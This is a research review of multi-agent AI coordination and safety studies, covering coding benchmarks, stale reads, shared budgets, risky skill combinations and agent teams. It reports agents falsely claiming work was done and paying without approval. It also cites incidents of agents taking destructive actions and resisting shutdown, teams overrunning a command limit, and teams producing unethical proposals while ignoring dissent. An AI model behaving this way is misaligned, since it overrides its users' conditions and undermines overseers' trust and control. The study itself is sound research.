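*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tests coordination in software development, where each agent's changes affect what the other must take into account. In each of the 652 tasks, two agents start with the same version of an open-source program, and each must add a different feature. The features are compatible, but both usually require changes to the same or related code. The agents work on separate branches, so neither has access to the other's code, but they can message each other at any time. At the end, the evaluation software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features.

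A merge conflict occurs when both agents have changed the same part of a file and the merging tool cannot determine which version to keep. If an ordinary merge did not produce code that passed the tests, the software tried keeping both sets of changes. If that failed too, it used a small model trained to resolve simple conflicts. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the merged code passed all the tests. The last two columns count ordinary merges only. The single-agent percentages come from the counts of successful tasks that Khatua and colleagues report.

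| Model | One agent adds both features | Two agents without messages | Two agents with messages | Ordinary merge, without messages | Ordinary merge, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3 | 27.9 | 27.9 | 13.9 | 20.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1 | 27.3 | 25.9 | 12.3 | 16.7 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2 | 14.9 | 14.0 | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6 | 14.7 | 13.3 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

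Across the five models, single agents completed 1,039 tasks and pairs with messaging completed 558, a drop of 46%. Khatua and colleagues report a drop of 30% in their abstract and 41% after adjusting for task difficulty, but single agents did better in every version of the comparison.

Messages significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models but did not significantly change any model's final success rate. With ordinary merges, messages raised GPT-5's success rate by 6.5 percentage points, but the later repair steps brought pairs without messages to the same final result. The agents used up to a fifth of their steps on communication. Much of it was about which lines each agent would edit, which helps avoid conflicts but does not ensure that the two features work together.

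In one task, both agents had to add an option to a function that groups items in Jinja2, a program for generating web pages. The first agent's option controlled whether "CA" and "ca" belonged in the same group, and the agent stated that it should be off by default. The agents exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. The second agent then added both options to avoid a merge conflict and reported that the first agent's option was on by default. Neither agent caught the mismatch, and the task failed.

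To find the causes of such failures, Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed runs and assigned each to one of three gaps:

| Gap | Share | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | One agent explained its work, but the other acted as if that work would not exist | An agent ignored code that its partner had said it would insert |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent did not do what it had promised | An agent reported adding a check that was missing from the merged code |
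| Communication | 26% | The agents did not exchange the information or decisions they needed | An agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer |

In an expectation failure, the information arrived but the agent did not act on it, so the loss is at the last of the four steps. Communication failures include facts that an agent never sent. Commitment failures fit the sequence less well, because the message arrives and the partner uses it, but it is false or becomes false. The partner cannot discover this before the merge because it has no access to the other branch. The shares are rough because they come from only 50 runs. The true share of expectation failures could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 56%, so the order of the three gaps is uncertain.

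The ban on reading a partner's code also makes CooperBench more restrictive than many real projects, where programmers can look at each other's branches before merging. Its results are therefore limited as evidence about coding agents in ordinary use. They are better suited to showing whether agents can make up for a limited view by talking, which the agents in these tests mostly could not do.

### Newer models and fair comparisons

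HiddenBench and CooperBench tested models up to the generation of GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their results do not show how well models such as gpt-6-sol or Claude Opus 5.5, which Heng used, would perform on the same tasks. *TeamGym* includes the newer GPT-5.5, while *SILO-BENCH* tested only three open-weight models.

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models coordinate better. In CooperBench, the models that were better at working alone also completed more tasks in pairs, so a more capable model would probably raise the pairs' success rate. But the gap between working alone and working together did not shrink steadily with ability, and MiniMax-M2 lost a larger share of its success than the weaker Qwen models did. On HiddenBench, versions of GPT-5 did not substantially outperform GPT-4.1-Mini in teams, although they were better when they had all the facts. Gemini-2.5-Pro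 did much better in teams, so poor sharing is not a fixed property of language models. In the conversations that Li and colleagues examined, the best models pointed out when a fact was new to them and asked for missing ones.

Unequal computing budgets probably do not explain the gaps in HiddenBench and CooperBench, because the teams had more opportunity to compute than the single agents. In CooperBench, each agent could take up to 100 actions, so a pair had twice the allowance of a single agent. Khatua and colleagues found no benefit from raising the limit. In HiddenBench, the single agents answered without any discussion, while the teams talked for several rounds. Unequal budgets are harder to rule out in *TeamGym*, where only the two team conditions had the same budgets. Chu and Shen did not match the amount of computing between their methods either.

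The single-agent baseline shows what a system could achieve with all its information in one place, but that arrangement is not always possible. A hospital may not let one agent read every patient's record, for example, and large collections of data can overwhelm a single model. In *SILO-BENCH*, a single GPT-OSS-120B agent given the data for 100 agents succeeded on at most 20% of tasks of each type. The 100-agent teams did even worse.

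### How one agent loses an instruction

A single agent can lose information between its own steps. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task the harness may replace older parts of the context with a summary. The summary then acts as a message from the earlier steps to the later ones.

Suppose a teacher tells an agent to arrange a coach but not to pay for anything without her approval. The agent compares forty companies until its context is nearly full and has to be summarized. The summary describes the agent's progress well, listing the three best offers and giving booking the cheapest as the next step, but it omits the teacher's condition. The model continues with a clear task, a payment tool and no sign that it needs approval, so it pays for the coach without asking her.

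The payment was locally valid because nothing in the agent's context forbade it. The summary's local validity depends on whether the summariser's task included keeping the user's conditions. Such conditions are probably easy to lose because a user may state them only once, at the beginning, and they have no effect until the agent is ready to act. A summary that focuses on recent progress can therefore seem complete without them.

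*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) points out that this failure can happen without an attacker, because it results from routine memory management. The paper cites Yue's 2026 account of real incidents in which agents took destructive actions and resisted shutdown after summaries omitted safety instructions. These incidents show that the problem occurs outside the laboratory, but not how common it is.

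An agent can also disregard an instruction that is still in its context, just as the agent that Jiang and colleagues studied often acted against information it already had. The same survey of safety benchmarks cites work by Hadeliya and colleagues in which models' refusal rates shifted by 30% to 70% in contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. So if the agent pays for the coach without approval, an investigator can't identify the cause from the existence of a summary alone. The investigator would have to check whether the teacher's condition was still in the context when the agent paid, which is possible only if the harness has kept a copy of that context.

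## When components act on shared state at the same time

An agent can receive and use the fact it needs, and the result can still be wrong because another component changed that fact in the meantime. Suppose the transport and museum agents can both read and edit a shared plan for the school trip. The plan initially lists a coach arriving at 9:30 and no tour.

| Seconds | Museum agent | Transport agent | Arrival time in the plan |
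|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reads the arrival time | | 9:30 |
| 20 | Compares tours | Finds no tour in the plan and switches to a cheaper coach | 11:00 |
| 45 | Books the 10:00 tour | | 11:00 |

The museum agent acted on a stale read, a value that changes after a component reads it but before the component acts on it. Both agents' steps were locally valid, because the arrival time was correct when the museum agent read it and the transport agent had no tour to take into account. If either agent had finished before the other began, the second would have fitted its booking around the first.

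*Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same hazard in programming. One agent reads a file and writes code that calls a function in it, while another agent renames the function. Messages can also go stale. If one agent sends out a plan and a second corrects it, a third may already have started on the original.

A lost update occurs when one agent's change overwrites another's. For example, if two agents each open version 4 of a plan, add a note, and save the whole document, the second save erases the first agent's note.

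| Seconds | Transport agent | Museum agent | Notes in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reads version 4 | Reads version 4 | none |
| 30 | Saves the plan with the driver's phone number | Looks up the guide | phone number |
| 40 | | Saves the plan with the guide's name | guide's name |

The phone number is gone, although neither agent meant to delete it or received an error. The system can catch this by checking, whenever an agent saves the plan, whether the plan has changed since that agent read it. A stale read is harder to catch because the system has to check a value that the agent read but is not changing. The museum agent, for example, was booking a tour, and nothing in the booking referred to the coach.

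### Why long model calls widen the gap

Both hazards have long existed in databases, but database transactions can finish in microseconds. Yang and colleagues point out that a language model may reason for seconds or minutes between reading a value and acting on it, while a simple tool call takes milliseconds. Other agents can change the value several times while the model is still working from the old one.

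Suppose other agents change a value once a minute on average, at random times. The probability of at least one change in a gap of *T* minutes is then 1 − e^(−*T*), which is about 0.02% for ten milliseconds, 8% for five seconds and 63% for one minute.

The gap between reading shared state and acting on it often spans more than one model call. Heng notes that a price an agent read five turns ago still informs the order it places now. Khan (2026) estimates in *S-Bus* that an agent working through 15 steps of about five seconds each could rely on information up to 81 seconds old. Faster models narrow the gap, but longer reasoning and longer tasks widen it.

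### Detecting races from a log of reads

S-Bus is a server through which agents read and change shared text. It stores the text in named pieces, called shards, and gives each shard a version number that rises with every change. A commit is the moment at which a proposed change takes effect in shared state. Khan defines a structural race condition as a history in which:

- two agents both read a shard at version *v*;
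- each agent prepares a change to it;
- both commit their changes as updates to version *v*, without reading the shard again after the first commit.

The lost update in the school's plan fits this definition, with *v* = 4. Because the definition depends only on the order of reads and commits, a program can find such races in a log without understanding the text, but two harmless edits to different paragraphs also count as a race. The definition covers only one shard at a time, so it excludes the museum agent's stale read.

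The S-Bus server checks for both hazards. It logs the version of every shard an agent fetches and compares those versions with the current ones when the agent tries to commit a change. If any of them has changed, the server rejects the commit, and the agent has to read again and retry. Khan tested the server with the checks on and off, counting a commit as faulty if it took effect despite a conflict.

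| Test | Faulty commits, checks on | Faulty commits, checks off |
|---|---|---|
| Planted stale reads | 0 of 9,304 | 56% to 62% |
| 4 to 16 agents writing to one shard | 0 of 590 | 97.5% (4 agents) |
| Four agents designing a data pipeline | 0 of 638 | 590 of 639 |

The zeros show that the server rejects what its designer built it to reject. PostgreSQL and Redis, two widely used databases, did equally well in a larger test with 427,308 conflicts, so the method of checking is not new. The main advantage of S-Bus is that agents don't have to declare what they have read. The high rates without checks do not show how often races happen in practice. Khan attributes the rate in the pipeline test to its setup, in which four agents wrote at the same time to shards that all of them read.

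A more serious limit is that the server can log only what agents fetch through it. Once an agent has read a shard, the text stays in its context, and the agent can use it many steps later without fetching it again. Khan counted uses of shards across 8,400 steps, and agents had fetched the shard in the same step for only 26.1% of them. This share ranged from 16.4% to 48.9% depending on the programming task. The true overall share may be lower, because Khan counted only references that gave a shard's exact name.

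Coverage improves if the server also uses fetches from earlier steps. The server's log for the whole session contained 99.8% of the shards that agents reported using, but those reports were unreliable. A model judge rejected 32% of the claimed uses and a human annotator rejected 49%, so Khan puts the real coverage below 70%.

Two language models judged which uses were real in the same 400 cases and disagreed on some. Their agreement had a κ of 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The main model judge agreed more with the human annotator, with a κ of 0.69 over all 400 cases and 0.93 over the 93 that both considered clear.

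Those scores measure whether an agent used a shard. The evidence on whether the agents' final text was coherent is even weaker, because it comes from a single model judge, GPT-4o-mini, whose judgments Khan has not compared with people's.

| Arrangement | Judge's verdict, checks on | Judge's verdict, checks off |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent writes to its own shard (600 trials) | 100% coherent | 100% coherent |
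| Four agents write to one shard (180 trials) | 100% contradictory | 85.6% contradictory |

The first row could mean that stale reads did no harm in these tasks, or that the judge could not detect the harm. A plausible explanation for the second row is that the checks prevented lost updates but did not make the agents agree. Without checks, the changes of only one of the four agents survived each round. With checks, the rejected agents retried until most of their changes were in the text, including changes that contradicted one another. For example, one agent might set a portfolio's equity share at 65%, and the next might set it at 60%.

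### A limit that no component owns

Version checks also miss a failure that can occur when no agent reads or overwrites another's data. Suppose the school allows a total of 10 euros per pupil for the trip. Each agent keeps its own account and checks only that its own spending stays within 10 euros, so the agents' combined spending can exceed the limit.

| Seconds | Transport agent | Museum agent | Total per pupil |
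|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Has spent 0 | Has spent 0 | 0 |
| 30 | Buys coach seats for 6 | | 6 |
| 40 | | Buys tour tickets for 6 | 12 |

Each purchase passes the budget check because 6 is less than the budget of 10, but together they cost 12. Heng's Proposition 3.3 shows that, for any shared budget, two agents can each make a purchase that is valid from the same starting point, even though the two purchases together exceed the budget. In the proof, each agent spends the whole budget *B*, so each purchase is valid alone but the total is 2*B*.

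If each agent can spend any whole number of euros from 0 to 10, 121 combinations of amounts pass both checks, but 55 of them exceed the 10-euro budget. More generally, if one agent's check allows it to spend up to *q₁* and the other's allows up to *q₂*, each regardless of what the other spends, the total can reach *q₁* + *q₂*. Separate checks are therefore safe only if *q₁* + *q₂* ≤ 10. This means dividing the budget in advance, and with 5 euros each, neither agent could have made its purchase.

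Timing matters less here than for a stale read. The museum agent could wait an hour and still overspend, because its check does not include the cost of the coach. Showing both agents the total would help if they acted well apart in time, but if they acted close together, both could still read a total of 0 and then spend 6 each. Enforcing the limit reliably without dividing the budget requires an owner, a single part of the system that holds the limit and can refuse any purchase that would exceed it. The owner must also check the total and record the purchase in one step, so that no other purchase can happen in between.

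### Teams with a budget of 20 commands

Heng's Study IV tested whether language-model agents would respect a shared limit if they could see how much of it they had used. It used TeamBench, a benchmark that gives a planner, an executor and a verifier different permissions. One of its tasks limits the whole team to 20 commands. All agents used gpt-6-sol, and each condition had five runs.

| Condition | Runs over the limit | Commands per run |
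|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | median 70 |
| Team shown the live count | 4 of 5 | median 29 |
| Harness refuses further commands after 20 | 0 of 5 | 20 in every run |

A harness that refuses the 21st command makes exceeding the limit impossible, so the zero would hold for any number of runs. The other results are less certain because the sample is small. Four violations in five runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%, and the first two conditions differ by a single run. The median fell from 70 to 29, which suggests that the agents responded to the count, but not enough to stay within the limit.

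Enforcing the limit did not visibly reduce the teams' progress. On this task, teams with enforcement had an average partial score of 0.874, compared with 0.860 for ordinary teams, but five runs per condition are too few to rule out a moderate loss. Staying within the limit was far from enough to succeed. Across this task and two others, teams with an enforcing harness fully passed 2 of 15 runs, while ordinary teams and those shown the live count passed none.

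Heng presents the teams' exceeding of the command limit as a case in which no single command was a mistake. This is convincing for the ordinary teams, whose agents had no live count, but less so for the teams whose agents had one. At least half of those teams' runs reached 29 or more commands, too far over the limit for one or two badly timed reads to explain. An agent that saw the count pass 20 and ran another command either ignored the limit or did not regard it as its responsibility. If keeping to the limit was part of that agent's task, running the extra command was a component error. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for giving a limit an owner than for any explanation of why agents exceed it.

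An earlier round of the study shows that the owner of shared state has to track the right quantity. In 27 runs, a guard meant to enforce the budget made no difference to the results. It counted entries in the task's ledger, which the task already limited, instead of the commands the teams ran, which numbered between 22 and 67 against a limit of 20.

### A finished change that is undone

An agent's information about its own work can also go out of date. Suppose the transport agent books a coach, receives a confirmation and moves on, but the coach company's system then cancels the booking without notice. The confirmation is still in the agent's context, so the agent reports that the coach is booked.

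Heng's Study V created this situation in τ²-bench Telecom, a benchmark in which an assistant helps a customer with a phone problem. The customer controls the phone and the assistant controls the account at the phone company, so each can act on only part of the shared state. In some episodes, Heng silently undid an account change after the assistant made it. In others, Heng changed a fact on the account after the assistant read it but before the assistant acted on it.

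| Condition | Average score after a change was undone | Actions based on a stale value |
|---|---|---|
| No added checks | 0.00 | 10 of 10 |
| Checks when the assistant calls a tool | 0.07 | 10 of 10 |
| The same checks, plus a record of what the assistant read and changed | 1.00 | 0 of 10 |

Checks at call time test whether an action is allowed at that moment. The original change was allowed and succeeded, so the checks did not reject it. When the change was later undone, the assistant had no reason to make another call, so the checks did not run again. The harness in the last row kept monitoring the result and sent the assistant one notice when the result no longer held. The assistant then repeated the change in all 15 episodes, although nothing forced it to.

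Call-time checks did work when the event made the assistant's next action invalid, for example by withdrawing a permission. They reduced violations from 14 of 34 episodes to 0 of 35, as did the fuller harness. So the difference comes from what a system checks and when, and a simpler program that kept monitoring the result should do as well as Heng's harness.

The scores of 0.07 and 1.00 come from three tasks with five episodes each, and the failures were deliberate. The scores show how the systems respond when a change is undone, but not how often that happens. The benchmark's scoring also would not show how often agents act on stale values, because assistants with call-time checks acted on an old value in every stale-read episode and still received full marks.

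### How many failures are concurrency problems?

Yang and colleagues argue that many failures blamed on poor communication between agents are really concurrency problems, which arise when components read and change shared state at overlapping times. They define isolation as a result that the agents could also have produced by acting one at a time in some order. This suggests that a failure can reasonably be called a concurrency problem if taking turns would have prevented it.

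The stale read and the lost update in the school's plan both meet this test. Some of the failures in CooperBench probably do too, because an agent that started from its partner's finished code could have read the code instead of relying on messages about it. The hidden-profile failures do not meet it, because the facts in those tasks never changed. The overspending teams are doubtful cases, since taking turns would not stop an agent that ignores the count.

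Yang and colleagues cite the 36.9% of failures that the MAST taxonomy classes as inter-agent misalignment as evidence that concurrency problems are common. They attribute the whole class to stale reads and inconsistent state. But the class also includes agents that withhold information or fail to ask for clarification, which can happen without any writes to shared state. The figure is therefore at most an upper limit on the concurrency failures within that class. Nobody has counted how many failures in the class involved a stale read.

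Their figures from *SILO-BENCH* have a similar weakness. They attribute 67.1% of its failures to missing synchronisation and conflicting states, by adding the share of runs in which agents answered too early to the share in which they gave different answers. The sum may count some runs twice, because a run can fall into both groups. An agent that answered too early had a timing problem, because waiting for more data would have helped. But the numbers it used had not changed, so a check for stale reads would have found nothing.

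Experiments that change how agents share state are better evidence. Yang and colleagues cite a study by Geng and Neubig in which coding agents scored 63.3% when each had its own copy of the files and 55.5% when they shared one. A single agent scored 57.2%, so sharing one copy more than cancelled the benefit of the extra agents. In another system, CodeR, success fell from 22% to 10% without the graph that put dependent tasks in order, but this result is harder to interpret because removing the graph also removed the agents' plan.

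The claim is most plausible for the systems Yang and colleagues have in mind, such as coding assistants working in parallel, where agents change shared files, memories or messages during long model calls. Even for these systems, we don't know what share of failures concurrency causes. Yang and colleagues say that current benchmarks cannot separate failures of concurrency from failures of ability, and they call for tests that vary how often agents compete for the same state.

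## When safe components form an unsafe system

A property is compositional if a whole system has it whenever every component does. In the school trip example, each agent kept to the budget but together they exceeded it, so staying within a budget is not compositional. Spending nothing is compositional, because if no agent spends anything, neither does the system. Designers would like safety to be compositional, since they could then ensure a system is safe by checking each component separately.

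Suppose a school keeps the answers to Friday's test in a password-protected file so that pupils can't read them. One agent copies the week's course files, including the protected one, to a folder that pupils can open. Another agent sends pupils the school's usual password so that they can open their reading list. That password also opens the answer file, so pupils can now read the answers, although neither the file nor the password would have been enough alone.

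### What the theorem proves

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, states the problem in terms of capabilities and rules for combining them. Let *a* be having the locked file, *b* having the password and *c* reading the answers. The only rule is that *a* and *b* together yield *c*, which is forbidden. The closure of a set of capabilities, written cl, contains the set and everything that the rules yield from it. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. In the school example:

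- cl({*a*}) = {*a*}, so what the first agent provides is safe.
- cl({*b*}) = {*b*}, so what the second agent provides is safe.
- cl({*a*, *b*}) = {*a*, *b*, *c*}, so the two together are unsafe.

Two safe sets can therefore have an unsafe union. Spera proves this in Theorem 9.2 using only a three-capability example like this one.

Engineers often draw dependencies as a graph of pairwise links, where a link from *x* to *y* means that *x* alone is enough to obtain *y*. Such a graph can't express the school's problem. If it includes links from *a* to *c* and from *b* to *c*, each agent looks unsafe on its own, and if it omits them, the pair looks safe. Every capability reached in such a graph can be traced back to a single starting capability, which one of the agents must have had. So cl(*A* ∪ *B*) = cl(*A*) ∪ cl(*B*), and in these graphs two safe agents always form a safe pair. A designer could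 add a node for "has both the file and the password", but only after noticing that the combination matters.

The theorem proves only that some safe sets have an unsafe union, so it is narrower than the paper's title. It doesn't rule out checking the whole system. Spera shows that a group of agents is unsafe exactly when its combined capabilities include a minimal unsafe set, meaning an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one member is removed. If the rules are known, a program can compute the closure of the combined capabilities in time proportional to the size of the rules. Recognising a minimal unsafe set takes one closure calculation for the whole set and one more for each member left out, so Spera's claim that this is computationally hard is mistaken. The practical difficulty is knowing the rules, such as which password opens which file at the school.

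Spera acknowledges that logicians and researchers on concurrent systems already knew of the phenomenon, but claims that applying it to AI agents is new. Of 900 recorded runs from two public collections of tool-using tasks, 42.6% contained at least one step that needed several capabilities at once, as a travel itinerary needs both a flight and a hotel booking. Such joint dependencies are a large part of what makes tools useful together, and Spera did not count how many of them led to anything unsafe. Results from two further collections were still pending.

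### How often installed skills combine into a risk

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, looked for risky combinations of the skills that people install for AI agents. A skill is a bundle of instructions and scripts that gives an agent a new ability, such as managing a calendar. An agent can usually use all its installed skills in one session, so it has their combined capabilities.

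Wang and colleagues collected 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, and built a scanner called SkillReact that searches each skill's text and code for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over a network and starting other programs. They also defined ten forbidden combinations of these capabilities. The most common was reading files and sending data, which is forbidden because an agent that can do both could leak private documents.

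By this standard, 869 skills had a forbidden combination on their own. The other 651 passed, and they form 211,575 pairs. The scanner flagged a pair if its two skills together had a forbidden combination of capabilities. Some pairs matched more than one combination, so there were more matches than flagged pairs.

To find out how many matches were real, Wang and colleagues sampled 20 from each of the ten combinations. Two language models judged each match, then a person reviewed the evidence and both verdicts and made the final decision. A match counted as real if both skills had the capabilities in question and the risk was plausible. Of the 200 matches, 39 passed. Weighting the results by how common each combination was gives an estimate that 18.2% of all matches were real, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3% to 27.4%.

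| Quantity | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of individually safe skills | 211,575 | |
| Pairs that the scanner flagged | 47,075 | 22.25% of pairs |
| Matches in the flagged pairs | 78,878 | |
| Matches that are real risks (estimate) | about 14,400 | 18.2% of matches |
| Pairs with a real risk (estimate) | about 8,600 | 4.05% of pairs |

The 18.2% is a share of matches, not of flagged pairs. The estimate for pairs also relies on the assumption that each pair's matches are either all real or all false. Without that assumption, the data imply only that at most 6.78% of the pairs carry a real risk.

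Most matches were false because Wang and colleagues designed the scanner to miss as little as possible. It counted a mention of a capability in a skill's documentation as evidence that the skill had it, and this could include a statement that the skill did not need it. On a sample of 50 skills, the scanner's labels for file reading agreed with a language model's labels hardly more often than chance (κ = 0.03). Agreement was higher for sending data (κ = 0.50). A match was also false if both capabilities were genuine but no plausible use of the skills would connect them. For the most common combination, reading files and sending data, only 2 of the 20 sampled matches were real.

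The human check relied on one reviewer, who saw the models' verdicts before judging and upheld all 159 on which the two models agreed. The models may have been right each time, or their verdicts may have influenced the reviewer.

Even a real match can cause harm only if the system lets the two skills work together and the model uses them that way. Wang and colleagues sent six models the same harmful request while varying the skills described in the models' instructions. The models agreed to the request in 11 of 18 trials with a pair of skills that matched it and in 17 of 18 with no skills, so the pair did not make them more willing. However, the models had no working tools, so the test could not measure what the pair would have enabled them to do.

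Checking skills one at a time would still catch many problems. In a random pair of the 1,520 skills, there is an 82% chance that at least one failed the scanner's test by itself. Nobody has audited those individual failures, and many are probably false positives too, but they suggest that risky pairs of safe skills add to a larger problem with single skills.

### Updates that pass separately and fail together

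Changes to a single agent's harness can also be safe separately but unsafe together. Some harnesses update themselves, turning the agent's experience into new memories, instructions, skills or tools. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the risk with access to a bank account. One update to the agent's instructions adds Bob to a group of authorised users. Another adds an account to the agent's memory, and an existing rule lets the group use any account listed there. With only the first update, Bob has no account to use, and with only the second, the account is open only to the group's earlier members. With both, Bob can use the account, although no one decided that he should.

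To look for such cases, Zhang and colleagues ran an agent on the same request with four versions of its harness: the original, one with each update alone, and one with both. They kept a pair of updates only if the agent behaved safely without the combination and each update alone let it complete the task. A pair then counted as a failure if combining the updates led to a safety violation and the record of the agent's actions showed that the combination had caused it. They tested groups of three updates in the same way, requiring all seven versions with fewer updates to be safe.

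| Benchmark | Pairs that failed | Groups of three that failed |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

Testing every pair of updates would not be enough either. In the 18 cases in the last column, the agent was safe with any two of the updates but unsafe with all three.

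The number of combinations to test grows quickly. If a harness has *n* items in each of three types of component, there are 3*n*² pairs and *n*³ triples of items from different types. With 10 items of each type, that makes 1,300 combinations, and one new item adds another 120. Instead of testing them all, Zhang and colleagues built a monitor that checks likely combinations when the agent is about to act on them. On AgentDojo, it cut the failing pairs from 22 to 2 while checking about a third of the agent's proposed actions.

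The failure rates do not measure how common the problem is in practice, and Zhang and colleagues do not present them that way. All the tests used one model, Qwen3-32B, and placed updates from several existing methods in a common harness. The highest rate comes from only 11 pairs, so the true rate on that benchmark could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. An agent that occasionally breaks a rule will also sometimes behave safely in three versions and fail in the fourth by chance, which is why the inspection of its actions matters.

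### Teams that served the client better and broke more rules

SkillReact measures what an agent could do, whereas *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures what teams of agents did when a business goal conflicted with ethical rules. The paper defines an AI organisation as a team of agents that have different roles, communicate and work towards a common goal. It compares such teams with a single agent running the same model. It defines a model as aligned to the extent that the model follows the published rules its developer trained it on.

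Ten of the 12 tasks asked for a consultant's proposal to a client, such as a plan to make a bank's lending more profitable. Shen and colleagues based each one on conduct for which US authorities had penalised a company or an individual. The remaining tasks asked for software:

- A news recommender had to choose 50 articles that would attract as many views as possible, with misinformation below 5%. The data gave false articles more views on average.
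- A treatment policy for intensive-care patients had to keep costs low without missing cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

In the consultancies, managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and one agent wrote the proposal. When Shen and colleagues varied the design, these teams had 3 to 16 agents. In the software teams, which had up to 8 agents, a project manager divided the task among programmers who worked on shared code and approved each other's changes. To make the comparison fairer, single agents were given a list of the team's roles and told to simulate a discussion among them on the consulting tasks, and were allowed more steps on the software tasks.

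Seven language models graded each proposal for business value and, separately, for ethics. The ethics criteria came from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, so the ethics score measures how well a proposal follows that document. Shen and colleagues ran the software and counted views, false articles, costs and missed cases, so it needed no graders. They ran each consulting task 15 times and each software task 50 times. The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's, on scales from 0 to 1.

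| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business and worse on ethics in all three settings. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the differences nearly disappeared in consulting and sepsis but not in news, where the ethics scores of single agents and teams rose by the same amount, leaving the gap between them unchanged.

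Some of the consulting gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals score high on ethics and low on business. When Shen and colleagues excluded refusals, the ethics gap for Opus 4.1 fell from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original scale of 1 to 7, so refusals explain only about a fifth of it.

Human raters also found the gap. They judged 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams, with instructions to rate what a proposal would do and not how it was worded. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 and the single agents' 0.72. The automated graders gave the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85. Each proposal had only one human rater, recruited online and not an expert in ethics, so the ratings are better evidence of the gap's direction than of its size.

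Results for other models were mixed. Shen and colleagues report a similarly large gap for Claude Sonnet 4, but none for GPT-4.1, whose single agents also scored low on ethics. Teams of GPT-5-mini agents often did worse on business than single agents because they failed to send emails or formatted them incorrectly. Grading the GPT models against OpenAI's published rules showed a difference in only some tasks. All these models are older than Claude Opus 5.5, so current models may behave differently in teams.

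### How the safeguards disappeared

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages to one another to look for causes. They noticed that when a manager divided a task, it often left the task's ethical limits out of the instructions for each part. In the consultancies, agents with broad roles raised concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did their work without raising any. In the news task, 30 of the 50 single agents combined a language model's judgment with fixed safeguards, such as filters for unverified sources. Among the teams, 37 of 50 relied on a language model alone, almost always without explicit safeguards.

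In one news run, a team of agents drifted far from its instructions. The task limited misinformation to 5%, but one agent wrote documentation with a target of below 20% and a promise to minimise the spread of false articles. Another agent wrote ranking code that put the articles most likely to be false at the top, so 88% of the team's recommended articles were misinformation. The same ranking would make sense in a tool that sends suspicious articles to fact-checkers, so the agent may have lost track of the ranking's purpose. Shen and colleagues write that neither agent could see the other's work, but the programmers shared a codebase, so they could probably have compared the documentation with the code.

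Some agents objected to what their team was doing, but their objections rarely changed the result. In the consultancies, other agents ignored emails about ethical concerns and later stopped writing to the senders, so the agent that wrote the proposal heard mainly from those who had gone along with the plan. Some agents kept a questionable recommendation and added a caveat, or suggested records that would help the client defend it.

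The programmers also reviewed each other's work poorly. In another news run, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the change without pointing out the conflict. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and approved the work if it passed.

These examples fit the definition of a coordination failure to different degrees. An agent that correctly calculates a loan's profits may have done everything its task required, but one that reads a warning and drops the sender from its mailing list had the information it needed, so its own conduct was at fault.

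The explanation is plausible, but Shen and colleagues did not test it directly. They could have repeated the ethical limits in every agent's instructions and measured whether the gap closed. They say in their introduction that adding reviewers failed to close the gap in their experiments, but they report no results from those experiments.

### Does the arrangement matter more than the model?

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh et al., 2026) argues that the interaction topology of a team of agents determines its safety and fairness, while the size and alignment of the models only make topology's effects stronger or weaker. Interaction topology means which agents communicate, in what order, and how the system combines their decisions.

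Bajaj and colleagues gave 5,760 invented loan applications to four agents with fixed instructions: a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. The agents judged each application in turn, reading the earlier judgments, and the last one decided. The researchers tried all 24 possible orders of the agents while keeping the model, instructions and applications the same.

The order of the agents made a large difference. With a small Llama model (3 billion parameters), approval rates ranged from 67% when the risk manager went first to over 95% when the data scientist did. An applicant could therefore get a loan under one order and not under another, even if every agent followed its instructions both times. This is good evidence that a fairness requirement can fail because of how a system connects its components.

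The size of the effect is less clear. Bajaj and colleagues give a range of 14 percentage points for models with about 70 billion parameters, but elsewhere they report ranges of 59 points for small models and at least 21 for large ones. In both sets of figures, the effect is smaller in the larger models, which contradicts the paper's argument that the choice of order matters more in larger models.

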